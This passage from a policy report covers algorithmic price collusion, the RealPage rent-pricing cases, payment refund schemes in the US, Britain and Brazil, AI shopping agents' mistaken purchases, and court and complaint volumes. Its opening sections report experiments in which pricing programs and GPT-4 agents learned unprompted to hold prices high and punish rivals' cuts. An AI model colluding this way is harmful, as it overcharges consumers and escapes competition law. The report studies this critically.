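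The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to their earlier high prices. This is how a cartel punishes a member that cheats, and it is the best evidence that the programs had learned a strategy rather than failed to compete.

Critics reply that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years. Firms can avoid the wait by training the software on simulated or historical data first, but a program trained against one opponent may not cooperate with a different one in the real market.

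The imaginary market was also very simple, with few sellers and steady demand. The 85% figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, which is still far from competitive. The learning method matters too. Clark and Ershov note that some designs make competition stronger, and that theorists disagree about which outcome to expect.

The objection about slow learning is weaker for language models, because they arrive already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of pricing agents based on GPT-4 into a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, and soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. For example, agents charged less when reminded that a lower price usually sells more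 goods. The agents also wrote down their plans, and concerns in those plans about starting a price war helped to keep prices high.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided them among themselves without exchanging messages. But GPT-4 is an old model by 2026 standards, and a simulated market has no new entrants, stock shortages or customers who leave.

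In data on real prices, margins rose after pricing software spread, and also when one firm became slower than its rivals. In simulations, programs can learn to punish price cuts without anyone planning it. A court would want to know whether a particular shop's software did this in a real market, and nobody has yet shown that.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Competition law mostly forbids firms from agreeing on prices, not from charging high prices. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act applies to contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and the EU's equivalent applies to agreements and "concerted practices". A fuel station owner who sees a rival's price across the road and matches it breaks neither law. Courts could hardly order the owner to ignore the rival's price, and they have no reliable way to tell what the price would have been under competition.

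Existing law works well when people agree to fix prices and use software to do it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), for example, describes how British investigators found that online poster sellers had used simple pricing programs to run a cartel on Amazon.

If pricing programs coordinate by themselves, there may be no agreement for a court to find. Clark and Ershov see a possible advantage for regulators in software, because its pricing rules exist in code and not only in people's heads. A regulator could simulate a rival's price cuts and flag a program if it retaliates. Brown and MacKay's work suggests this test would miss some harmful programs. In their model, even a rule that gently follows a rival's price can support cartel prices, and nobody could distinguish it from ordinary competition without detailed knowledge of demand.

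### RealPage and shared software

Competitors who use the same pricing software are a harder case. RealPage sold landlords software that used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. They argued that the landlords had in effect let RealPage coordinate their rents.

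In December 2023 a federal judge in Nashville ruled that the renters could pursue their main claims but would have to prove that the arrangement harmed competition. A judge in Seattle, considering similar claims against another software company, Yardi, treated the alleged arrangement as automatically illegal. Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a comparable case on appeal in August 2025. The court held that hotels do not break the law merely by each buying the same pricing software. The guests did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

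The Nashville case ended without a verdict. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a court filing of 15 October 2026 approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and agreed to change some of their practices. The settlement covers rent paid from October 2018 to November 2025, so some tenants will have waited eight years.

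Renters recovered an uncertain share of their losses. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that rent-setting software had cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. That estimate is contested and includes landlords outside this case. But if the true harm were only a tenth as large, seven years of it would total about $2.7 billion, and the fund would cover about 14% of that before lawyers' fees. American law allows triple damages for plaintiffs who win such cases, but settlements also reflect the chance that they would have lost.

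The US Justice Department sued RealPage separately in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, the software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

Several states have continued with their own claims. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that they asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal made their case pointless. One landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

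### State laws in late 2026

States have also begun to change their laws. A New York law passed in October 2025 bars landlords from using software to coordinate rents, even if the software draws only on public data. A California law in force since January 2026 covers "common pricing algorithms" in any industry, meaning methods used by two or more firms that rely on competitors' data. It forbids firms from using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently.

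State rules on algorithmic pricing had become an increasingly complex patchwork by September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* (2026). Terziev and Gulker (2026) object in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that vague and inconsistent laws leave companies unsure what they may do. Many of the newest measures address another practice, in which a shop uses personal data to charge each customer a different price. The Associated Press's *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026) reports that Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have restricted this practice.

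None of these laws clearly applies to a retailer that uses its own software to respond to public prices, the situation Brown and MacKay studied. Monopoly law can apply to a single firm, and the Federal Trade Commission relied on it in a 2023 complaint against Amazon that covers the company's pricing software. But monopoly law generally requires proof of market power, and a retailer that changes its prices quickly may not have that power.

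*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) proposes regulating when and how firms set prices. Petrol markets already have such rules. Austria lets stations raise prices only once a day but cut them at any time, and Western Australia makes each station keep its price for 24 hours. These rules restrict pricing in advance, and regulators can enforce them without proving that firms agreed on prices or calculating a competitive price. The drawback is that prices adjust more slowly when costs or demand change.

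Online marketplaces could do something similar without a new law. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) points out that sellers' price changes on a site like Amazon pass through the platform's systems, so the platform can decide whether competing sellers update together or at different times. But the platform may not choose the timing that is best for shoppers. Brown and MacKay's 2025 paper shows that a platform that puts sellers' profits first has reason to give some sellers faster pricing than others, because this weakens competition among them.

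## What instant payments and card refunds show

Shoppers rarely notice when pricing software overcharges them. Wrong payments are easier to spot because they appear on bank statements, and American banks have had legal deadlines for handling complaints about them since the 1970s. Bank transfers that once took days now take seconds. Payments are therefore the best existing test of whether a remedy can work when money moves too fast for anyone to stop it.

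### Deadlines built around the monthly statement

In the United States, Regulation E, which implements a 1978 federal law, covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains the deadlines for reporting and resolving errors. A customer can report an error by phone up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows it. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate. It can take 45 calendar days, or 90 for a debit card purchase, but only if it first returns the disputed money to the customer's account, less up to $50 in some cases. If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. If it finds none, it must explain why in writing and can take the money back.

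Because of this provisional credit, a slow investigation does the customer little harm. When a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, the bank must also show that the customer authorised it, and it cannot make the customer complain to the shop or the police before it investigates. However, Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve System Violations in 2024* reports that examiners cited some banks for missing the 10-day deadline for provisional credit.

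But the rules depend on customers reading their statements. If an error occurs just after a statement date, the customer may have about 90 days to report it. An agent that makes one wrong purchase a day will have made about 90 by the deadline, and nothing in Regulation E stops it in the meantime. A customer who misses the deadline may also be liable for all later unauthorised transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

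### Millions of disputes without a judge

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, a law firm's guide to purchases by AI agents, notes that federal law typically limits a customer's loss from unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard usually waive that amount, and their rules also determine which business covers the loss.

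A card dispute starts when the cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. If the complaint fits one of the network's standard reasons, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, the bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can accept this chargeback or send evidence against it, such as proof of delivery. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides, and the loser pays a fee of several hundred dollars. That is more than most purchases are worth, so both sides have reason to settle earlier.

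Chargebacks worldwide will reach 324 million a year by 2028, 24% more than in 2025, according to a forecast in a Mastercard report cited by TechRound, a technology news site. This implies about 261 million in 2025, or eight every second.

Card networks can handle so many disputes because every bank and merchant has agreed to the rules in advance. The standard reasons for disputes also limit what anyone has to prove. If a merchant goes bankrupt or disappears, its bank has to cover the refund. Networks can fine merchants with too many chargebacks or stop them from accepting cards, which gives honest but careless merchants a reason to improve.

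However, the results are not always fair. Merchants often don't contest disputes over small sales because doing so would cost more than the sale was worth, and some cardholders dispute purchases they really made.

### Britain makes payment firms pay for scams

Britain's Faster Payments system moves money between bank accounts in seconds and has no equivalent of a chargeback. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, fraudsters exploit this by persuading victims to send the money themselves, for example by pretending to be their bank. APP fraud cost British consumers £460 million in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

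Before October 2024, refunds depended largely on where the victim banked. Firms that had signed a voluntary code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Other firms refunded 17%, not counting TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The firm that held the fraudster's account generally paid nothing.

Refunds have been compulsory since 7 October 2024. The victim's payment firm must normally refund the money within five business days and can recover half of it from the firm that received the payment. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after industry objections, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The victim's firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless a vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

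According to the Payment Systems Regulator's latest figures (2026), firms refunded £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88% of the losses in eligible claims, and closed 82% of claims within five business days. Frontier Economics also counts losses outside the rule, such as payments to crypto exchanges, so its refund rate for the first year is lower, at 65%, up from 54%.

The victims' payment firms recovered little of this money from the fraudsters, only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. Refunds were quick because the firms used their own money and did not have to wait for anyone to find the thief.

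### What changed when firms had to pay

Payment firms now had a reason to stop scams before the money left. One firm, which had not signed the voluntary code, told Frontier Economics that the rule led its chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls. The firm then introduced machine-learning models, clearer warnings, and software that holds risky payments until someone has checked them. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms also began to look harder for fraudsters among their own customers, because they now had to pay half the refund when a scam payment went to one of their accounts.

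Scam losses, counted by the date of each scam, fell by about 21% from their 2023 level, or £73 million a year. They fell from £181 to £116 per million pounds sent through Faster Payments. These figures include only scams that victims reported within six months. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light, so their trend is still unknown.

The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics compared firms by how much fraud they had to begin with. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money each reduced that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest reduction was 23% and some firms achieved none. This pattern is consistent with firms reducing fraud to avoid paying refunds, since the worst firms had the most to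 lose. But firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, and some were probably catching up with controls that their competitors already had.

Two other protections changed in October 2024. Payee-name checks, which compare the name the payer types with the name on the account, spread to more firms. The largest banks had used them since 2020 and already covered about 90% of transactions, so the extension probably had a modest effect. At the end of the month, a new law let payment firms delay a transfer for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Previously they had only until the end of the next business day. Comparing losses before and after that month cannot separate the effects of the three changes.

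The power to delay payments lets people intervene in a system that is otherwise too fast for them. Software can score every transfer in a fraction of a second and hold only the suspicious ones while staff phone the customer. In the most serious cases, staff have to persuade a customer who still believes the fraudster, which they call "breaking the spell". The drawback is that some genuine payments arrive late.

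Frontier Economics found that the stronger controls had made some payments more difficult, mainly riskier ones such as transfers abroad or to crypto exchanges. People continued to use Faster Payments more each year. Customers also did not become noticeably more careless, a common worry about generous refunds. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, though some said the standard was hard to apply. This is weaker evidence about the effect of refunds than it seems, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed, and people who have never heard of a refund are unlikely to take more risks because of it.

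Fraudsters may also have turned to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses from APP fraud that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule costs payment firms between £44 million and £56 million a year in extra prevention and administration, which is less than the £73 million fall in fraud. But if the rule caused the whole increase in fraud abroad, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after allowing for a similar fall in scams that victims had not yet reported. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefits probably exceed the costs, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

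### Brazil tries to get the money back

Brazil chose a different approach for Pix, the instant payment system that its central bank launched in 2020. Brazilians made almost 80 billion Pix payments in 2025, or about 2,500 per second, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026). Since 2021, a special return mechanism (MED, from its Portuguese initials) has let fraud victims reclaim money that is still in the recipient's account.

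Since October 2025, fraud victims have been able to report a Pix payment through a button in their bank's app. The recipient's bank must then freeze whatever remains of the money. The two banks have up to seven days to assess the claim, and if they confirm the fraud, the victim gets the frozen money back within eleven days of the report, according to The Paypers' *Pix introduces digital dispute feature for fraud cases*.

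In 2025 this process recovered an average of only 9.3% of the disputed money. Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), a presentation on improving the mechanism, explains that banks could freeze only the first account to receive the money, and fraudsters quickly moved it to others.

The improved mechanism follows the money through later accounts. Software at the central bank maps the payments that left the first account, picks the most likely routes, and sends the banks along them automatic instructions to freeze the funds. Each bank then checks whether its customer took part in the fraud. Money has to be returned from an account only if an unbroken chain of confirmed fraud links that account to the victim, which protects a shop that unknowingly sold something to the thief. In the central bank's example, a victim loses 1,000 reais and the first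 account is already empty, but three later recipients return 200, 50 and 750 reais.

The full tracing system began operating on 11 May 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0 de valores* (2026). The 9.3% figure predates the system, so it does not measure how well the system works. Comparing recovery before and after May 2026 would help, although other protections have changed too. In September 2025, for instance, the central bank extended to business accounts the recipient bank's power to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours. Brazil also limits potential losses by capping payments. Since November 2024, a person using an unregistered phone or computer has been able to send only 200 reais at a time and 1,000 reais a day.

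Swindlers also use the return mechanism to commit fraud. A swindler can pay a merchant, claim the payment was a mistake and ask for the money back, then report the original payment as fraud to be refunded a second time. Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir* (2026) reports that in 2026 the central bank gave merchants 80 days instead of 30 to contest false claims.

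Britain's 88% measures refunds, whoever paid for them, so it can't be compared with Brazil's 9.3% to judge how well banks recover stolen money. Britain's recovery rate is 16%, much closer to Brazil's, although the two countries count claims differently. Fraud, banking and reporting also differ between them, so the gap in recovery can't be attributed to any one rule. The gap in refunds is easier to explain, because British firms must pay even when the money is gone, while Brazilian banks generally return only what they can freeze.

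### When an agent buys the wrong thing

None of these systems easily covers a bad purchase made by a customer's own software. Sheppard Mullin gives the example of an agent that misunderstands its user's preferences and buys a more expensive product. The customer may call the charge unauthorised, while the bank and the merchant see a valid purchase by the customer's agent.

Under Regulation E, a customer who gives someone a debit card is liable if that person exceeds their authority, unless the customer has already told the bank that the person may no longer use the card. For example, a customer who gives a relative a card to buy milk is liable if the relative also buys a television. If courts treat an AI agent like the relative, its user would have to pay for its mistakes. But the rule refers to a "person" who received the card, and software is not a person, although the company that provides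 it might be. Credit card law raises a similar question, because a charge is not unauthorised if whoever made it had the cardholder's actual or apparent authority.

The table assumes that the agent ordered the wrong shoes by an honest mistake and that the shop sent exactly what it ordered.

| Payment system | Main grounds for a refund | Likely result for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer or debit card under Regulation E | The customer did not authorise the payment, or the bank made an error | Probably no refund, but unsettled |
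| Card chargeback | The customer did not authorise the payment, or the merchant did not deliver what it promised | Uncertain, depending on the agent's instructions |
| British reimbursement rule | A fraudster deceived the customer | No refund |
| Pix return mechanism | Fraud or a technical failure | No refund |
| Stablecoin | None, unless the seller has agreed to some | Depends on the seller |

The British and Brazilian schemes expressly exclude ordinary disputes about goods. The buyer can often still return the item under the shop's own policy or, in the European Union, within the 14-day withdrawal period. But buyers often cannot return purchases such as flights and concert tickets.

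Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a merchant can defeat a chargeback for fraud only by proving authorisation. AP2's signed mandates could help either side in such a dispute. A mandate with a $700 limit would support the customer if the agent spent $900, but would support the merchant if the agent booked an inconvenient flight with two connections for $650.

Payment law has a precedent for refunding payments that customers authorised. Under the European direct debit scheme, consumers give a company permission to collect money from their account, often without knowing the exact amount in advance. They can reclaim any payment within eight weeks without giving a reason. This works because the company usually has a continuing relationship with the customer and can bill them again if the refund was unjustified, which is harder for a shop that has sent a parcel to someone it doesn't know.

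### Who covers agents' mistakes in 2026

Visa and Mastercard have concentrated on showing merchants which agents they can trust. Visa's system gives agents credentials that banks can check during a payment. Mastercard's links an agent to a customer's account and to the permissions the customer gave. These systems could also help detect correlated errors. A network that knows which agent made each purchase could notice that one agent was causing an unusual number of disputes, but only after customers had complained.

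American Express has gone further and promised to cover mistaken purchases made through AI agents registered with it, TechRound reports. This promise comes closest to filling the gap between authorised and unauthorised payments, though it does not help people who use other cards or unregistered agents.

The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, has warned that agents could overwhelm dispute systems if they repeatedly order duplicates or misunderstand instructions. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute-handling software, says agents' methodical behaviour can look like automated fraud. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants that cannot prove authorisation to use their existing bot defences, which would also block legitimate agents.

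Regulators have so far concentrated on fraud. Even for fraud, Brazil's return mechanism does not yet include the firms that start Pix payments from a customer's account at another bank, though a shopping agent might well use such a firm. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) lists adding them as work for 2027 or later.

Stablecoin payments, which buyers cannot reverse, offer the least protection. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed an interpretation of Regulation E that would have covered many stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal in May. A law Congress passed that July regulates stablecoin issuers' reserves and requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order, but it does not create anything like a chargeback. Buyers and sellers can agree to use escrow, in which software or a third party holds the money until the goods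 arrive, but then the seller gives up the immediate payment that makes stablecoins attractive.

Britain's experience suggests that firms will build controls that work at machine speed if they have to pay for the losses. But that doesn't mean banks should pay for agents' mistakes. A bank can recognise a fraudster's account from the pattern of payments, but it can't tell from that pattern that an agent chose the wrong pair of shoes. If it had to cover such errors, it might refuse payments by agents. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees made a similar complaint about the British rule, which requires payment firms to cover losses from scams that often begin on social media or by phone.

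The company that runs the agent can do more to prevent wrong purchases, because it can see what the customer asked for and can correct the software. Link, Stripe's digital wallet, currently leaves the cost of wrong purchases with the user. A rule that moved that cost to the company running the agent would need to define a mistake, since a customer who regrets buying a $900 coat would have an incentive to blame the agent.

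## What official records show about the speed of courts and regulators

When no refund scheme covers a wrong purchase, the buyer can still sue or complain to a regulator. Official statistics show that some of these cases take years, but many end much sooner.

### How long lawsuits take

In the year to June 2026, the median civil case in the US federal courts took 6.9 months from filing to conclusion, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. Cases that went to trial took a median of 33.7 months, but U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* lists only 1,462 trials among the 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, or about one in 240.

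A year earlier the median was 22.5 months, probably because of lawsuits over a single product, military earplugs. Hundreds of thousands of people had sued over them in one Florida court. CPR's *MDL Cases Soar*, published by a dispute-resolution institute, highlights an official report that describes this as the largest docket of its kind in history. In the year to June 2025, federal courts closed 587,183 cases of all kinds, up from 394,999, and the number of pending civil cases more than three years old fell by more than half. Closing old cases raises the median age of the cases that end, so the median was highest in a year when courts made unusual progress. A fault in a popular shopping agent could lead to a similarly large number of nearly identical claims.

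Few shoppers could use a US federal court, which normally hears claims under federal law or disputes over more than $75,000 between people from different states. The county court in England and Wales is closer to what they need. Its small claims, normally worth up to £10,000, took a median of 41 weeks to reach trial in April to June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). Larger claims took 55.9 weeks. Most cases end before trial. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 454,000 new claims in the last quarter of 2025, but only 65,000 defended claims and 13,000 that went to trial.

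### From misconduct to refund

Regulators can get money back for people who would never sue. In April 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the AA, a motoring company, to refund over £760,000 to more than 80,000 learner drivers, or about £9.50 each. It also fined the company £4.2 million. The AA's driving schools had left a compulsory £3 booking fee out of the price customers first saw. Duane Morris' *Driving away drip pricing* (2026) reports that the practice lasted from April to December 2025, and TLT's *CMA issues first fine for breach of consumer law* notes that the penalty came five months after the CMA formally opened the case.

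The CMA could move this fast because, since April 2025, it has been able to rule on breaches of consumer law and impose fines without going to court. By the time of the AA order, it had opened investigations into 14 businesses under these powers, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA issues first consumer protection fine under the DMCCA*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took much longer over Amazon's Prime subscriptions. It sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their knowledge. The $2.5 billion settlement covers sign-ups from June 2019 onwards, according to ClassAction.org's *Historic $2.5B Amazon Prime FTC Settlement Offers Major Refunds for Consumers Nationwide*. Amazon began sending refunds in November 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon is sending out Amazon Prime FTC settlement refunds. What to know* (2025). Customers who had to file a claim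 were due to be paid in late 2026, Fox 29's *Amazon refund settlement* reports, so some will have waited seven years after signing up.

| Process | Time taken |
|---|---|
| US federal civil case, filing to conclusion (median) | 6.9 months |
| English small claim, filing to trial (median) | 41 weeks |
| AA booking fee, first unlawful charge to refund order | About 12 months |
| US federal civil case, filing to trial (median) | 33.7 months |
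| Amazon Prime, first covered sign-up to first refunds | Nearly 6½ years |

The harm may stop long before customers receive refunds. The AA's practice ended about a month after the CMA opened its case and four months before the order. According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon made Prime easier to cancel in April 2023, under pressure from the agency and two months before the lawsuit, though the settlement covers sign-ups until June 2025. A company with a legal department and a reputation to protect can respond to an open investigation well before any ruling.

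### Orders within hours or days

Judges can act the same day if waiting would do lasting damage. Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets them issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The applicant must swear to facts that show immediate and irreparable injury, and the applicant's lawyer must describe any attempt to notify the other side or explain why notice should not be required. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Keeping the restriction until trial requires a preliminary injunction, for which the applicant must notify the other side and show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favor the injunction. Applicants usually have to put up money in case the order turns out to be wrong.

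Most shoppers cannot meet the irreparable harm test for an emergency order. Courts generally do not count a loss that money can repair, so a mistaken $200 purchase is unlikely to qualify, even if an agent repeats it every day. Federal law lets the FTC seek an order without proving irreparable harm, and in fraud cases judges often freeze a firm's assets before its owners know about the case. But the agency must first notice the fraud and gather evidence, which can take months. An emergency order must also go to someone who can carry it out, such as a platform that can switch the agent off.

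The standard federal tables do not report how long temporary restraining orders take. Legal Newsline describes a study by the legal data firm Lex Machina that covered these orders and other early requests in Harris County, Texas. The study found that courts there ruled substantially faster on several types of early request in 2025, after the state had created new courts in the county. Some of the delay in court therefore comes from a shortage of judges.

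### When one side files by the thousand

The volume of cases may overwhelm a court sooner than delay does. American debt collection is an example that long predates AI agents. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that debt claims in state courts had grown from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, when they made up a quarter of all civil cases. Where data existed, more than 70% ended in a default judgment, in which the claimant wins because the defendant did not respond.

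In 2014 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued a Georgia law firm, Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, and alleged that one of its lawyers had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years. That is about one every two minutes of the working day, which would leave the lawyer little time to look at each claim.

The English county court received 571,250 claims between April and June 2026, the most in any quarter since the current statistics began in 2009. Officials linked the rise to claims over parking on private land. Legal Futures reports that the court issued 368,000 judgments, 94% of them by default. An earlier issue of the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* attributes the volume of claims largely to claimants who file in bulk.

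Many of these defendants do owe the money, but the court can issue so many judgments only because nobody tests the evidence in most cases. This puts people whose agents buy on credit at risk, because a buyer who never knew about an order may also ignore a letter about the debt.

AI could help defendants respond, but that would add to the court's workload. If defendants had contested a fifth of the default judgments from that quarter, the court would have had about 69,000 more defended cases, which is more than the total number of defended cases in the last quarter of 2025.

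### Complaints and lawsuits written with AI

The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that complaints to the bureau, which passes them on to financial companies, rose from 352,400 in 2019 to 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. The bureau still sent on 97% of the complaints meant for companies within a day, and the companies answered 99.6% on time, which normally means within 15 days. Fewer than 1% of complaints brought the consumer money, and another 37% led to other relief, such as a corrected record. Payments were rare partly because 88% of complaints concerned credit reports, where people mostly want a correction. By comparison, 12% of credit card complaints ended in a payment.

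AI is only one of several causes of the surge in complaints. The CFPB also blames credit repair firms that use complaints as a business tool and influencers who urge their social media followers to complain. *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (McKenna, 2026) compared 3.8 million published complaints and found that three in five of those from 2025 matched another word for word. Chatbots rarely write the same letter twice, so templates probably account for much of the surge.

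The surge in complaints, whatever its cause, makes harm harder to detect. The CFPB says it can no longer rely on complaints to show what is happening in the market, so a faulty shopping agent could go unnoticed for longer. The bureau has added identity checks and now tells people to take credit report errors to the reporting companies first. It has also proposed cutting its complaints team by 40% from its early 2025 size, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

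The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* argues that the bureau is deliberately making it harder to report real abuses. Many complaints seem to have had some basis. The three big credit reporting companies closed 2.1 million of them with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before, though companies did not all define such relief the same way.

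Federal courts have seen a smaller rise. For two decades, about 11% of non-prisoner civil cases involved someone without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, 18,280 more than the earlier average, or about 27 more per federal judgeship. The growth came in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and not in patent or securities cases. The cases did not end sooner, and by mid-2025 they were generating more than twice as many court filings and orders in their first six months as before. A detector flagged AI-written text in 1% of sampled complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It wrongly flagged one of 800 complaints from before the AI period.

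The extra lawsuits have not been obviously successful. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied complaints by people without lawyers in two large categories of federal case. Complaints that looked AI-written cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and they were no more likely to win. Plaintiffs without lawyers did badly before AI too, losing 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. The higher dismissal rate may be because AI encouraged people with weaker cases to sue, rather than because it hurt their chances. Neither study can prove that AI caused the rise in lawsuits, because everyone gained access to it at the same time.

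### Hoffman's arms race

The law professor David Hoffman, in *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes*, expects something similar in disputes that never reach a court. Companies used to have the advantage because they could afford lawyers and their customers could not. Now a customer can produce a letter like a lawyer's for almost nothing, and the company's software can reply. Hoffman predicts long exchanges between bots about what words like "timely" and "reasonable" mean in contracts that nobody read. He expects companies to then redraft their contracts, shifting power slightly towards themselves, and most of the effort on both sides to be wasted.

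Hoffman also thinks AI firms are selling computing power below cost. When prices rise, companies will still afford software that delays and denies claims, but customers will give up. Reputation will not restrain the companies, because fake reviews drown out real ones and a landlord with 30,000 flats can ignore one angry tenant. Hoffman prefers structural remedies. States could make insurers publish data on the claims they deny, or set up an agency to measure and publish how hard companies make it to complain or cancel. Subsidised AI for legal aid groups is a third option, but Hoffman considers it less realistic.

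The CFPB's figures fit the prediction that disputes will multiply, but they don't necessarily support the view that the effort is wasted. If cheap complaint letters help more people make successful claims, Shavell's theory of deterrence implies that firms will take more care to avoid mistakes. The forecast about prices is also doubtful, because a complaint letter needs little computing power and free models that run on a home computer can already write one. Companies could still outspend their customers in a long dispute.

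### Faster ways to decide

eBay built the best-known high-volume system. A buyer reports that an item never came or did not match its description, and the seller has three business days to put it right. If the seller does not, the buyer can ask eBay to decide, which it usually does within 48 hours. Either side can appeal to eBay within 30 days. Colin Rule, who ran online dispute resolution for eBay and its payment arm PayPal, put the caseload at more than 60 million disputes a year, of which software settled about 90% without staff. That is about 170 times the number of civil cases filed in the US federal courts in the year to June 2026. Rule also reported that most buyers used the site more after a dispute, even if they lost, unless it had dragged on for more than six weeks. But customers' satisfaction does not show that the decisions were right, and eBay has not published an independent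 check of their accuracy.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a public body with legal powers, opened in 2016. It handles small claims up to C$5,000 and disputes between owners of flats, among other cases. A free online questionnaire first explains the law and suggests ways to settle. If that fails, the two sides negotiate, then a case manager tries to help them agree, and finally a tribunal member decides, usually from written evidence. The tribunal receives several thousand disputes a year and typically takes months to resolve one, so it is more convenient than a court but not much faster. It publishes its decisions so outsiders can check the reasoning. Since 2022, the losing side in a small claim can no longer demand a new trial and can only ask a higher court to review the decision on limited grounds.

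China's three internet courts, opened in Hangzhou in 2017 and in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018, run the whole court process online, from filing claims and submitting evidence to holding hearings by video. According to a report by China's Supreme People's Court, they had accepted 118,764 cases by October 2019. The average case took 38 days, about half the usual time, and the average hearing lasted 45 minutes. The losing side can appeal to a higher court, but the report says 98% of first rulings ended the dispute. Few appeals may mean people thought the rulings were fair or saw no point in appealing. Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, and critics worry that Alibaba, often a litigant in the Hangzhou court, also helped build that court's technology.

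The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has gone furthest in letting software do the analysis. Its AI arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. Both sides submit documents, check the software's summaries and can then correct its analysis of the case. A human arbitrator reviews the result and issues the award, according to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*. AAA-ICDR says it trained the system on its own past construction awards, so the system may repeat any bias in them. Courts can overturn arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator's bias.

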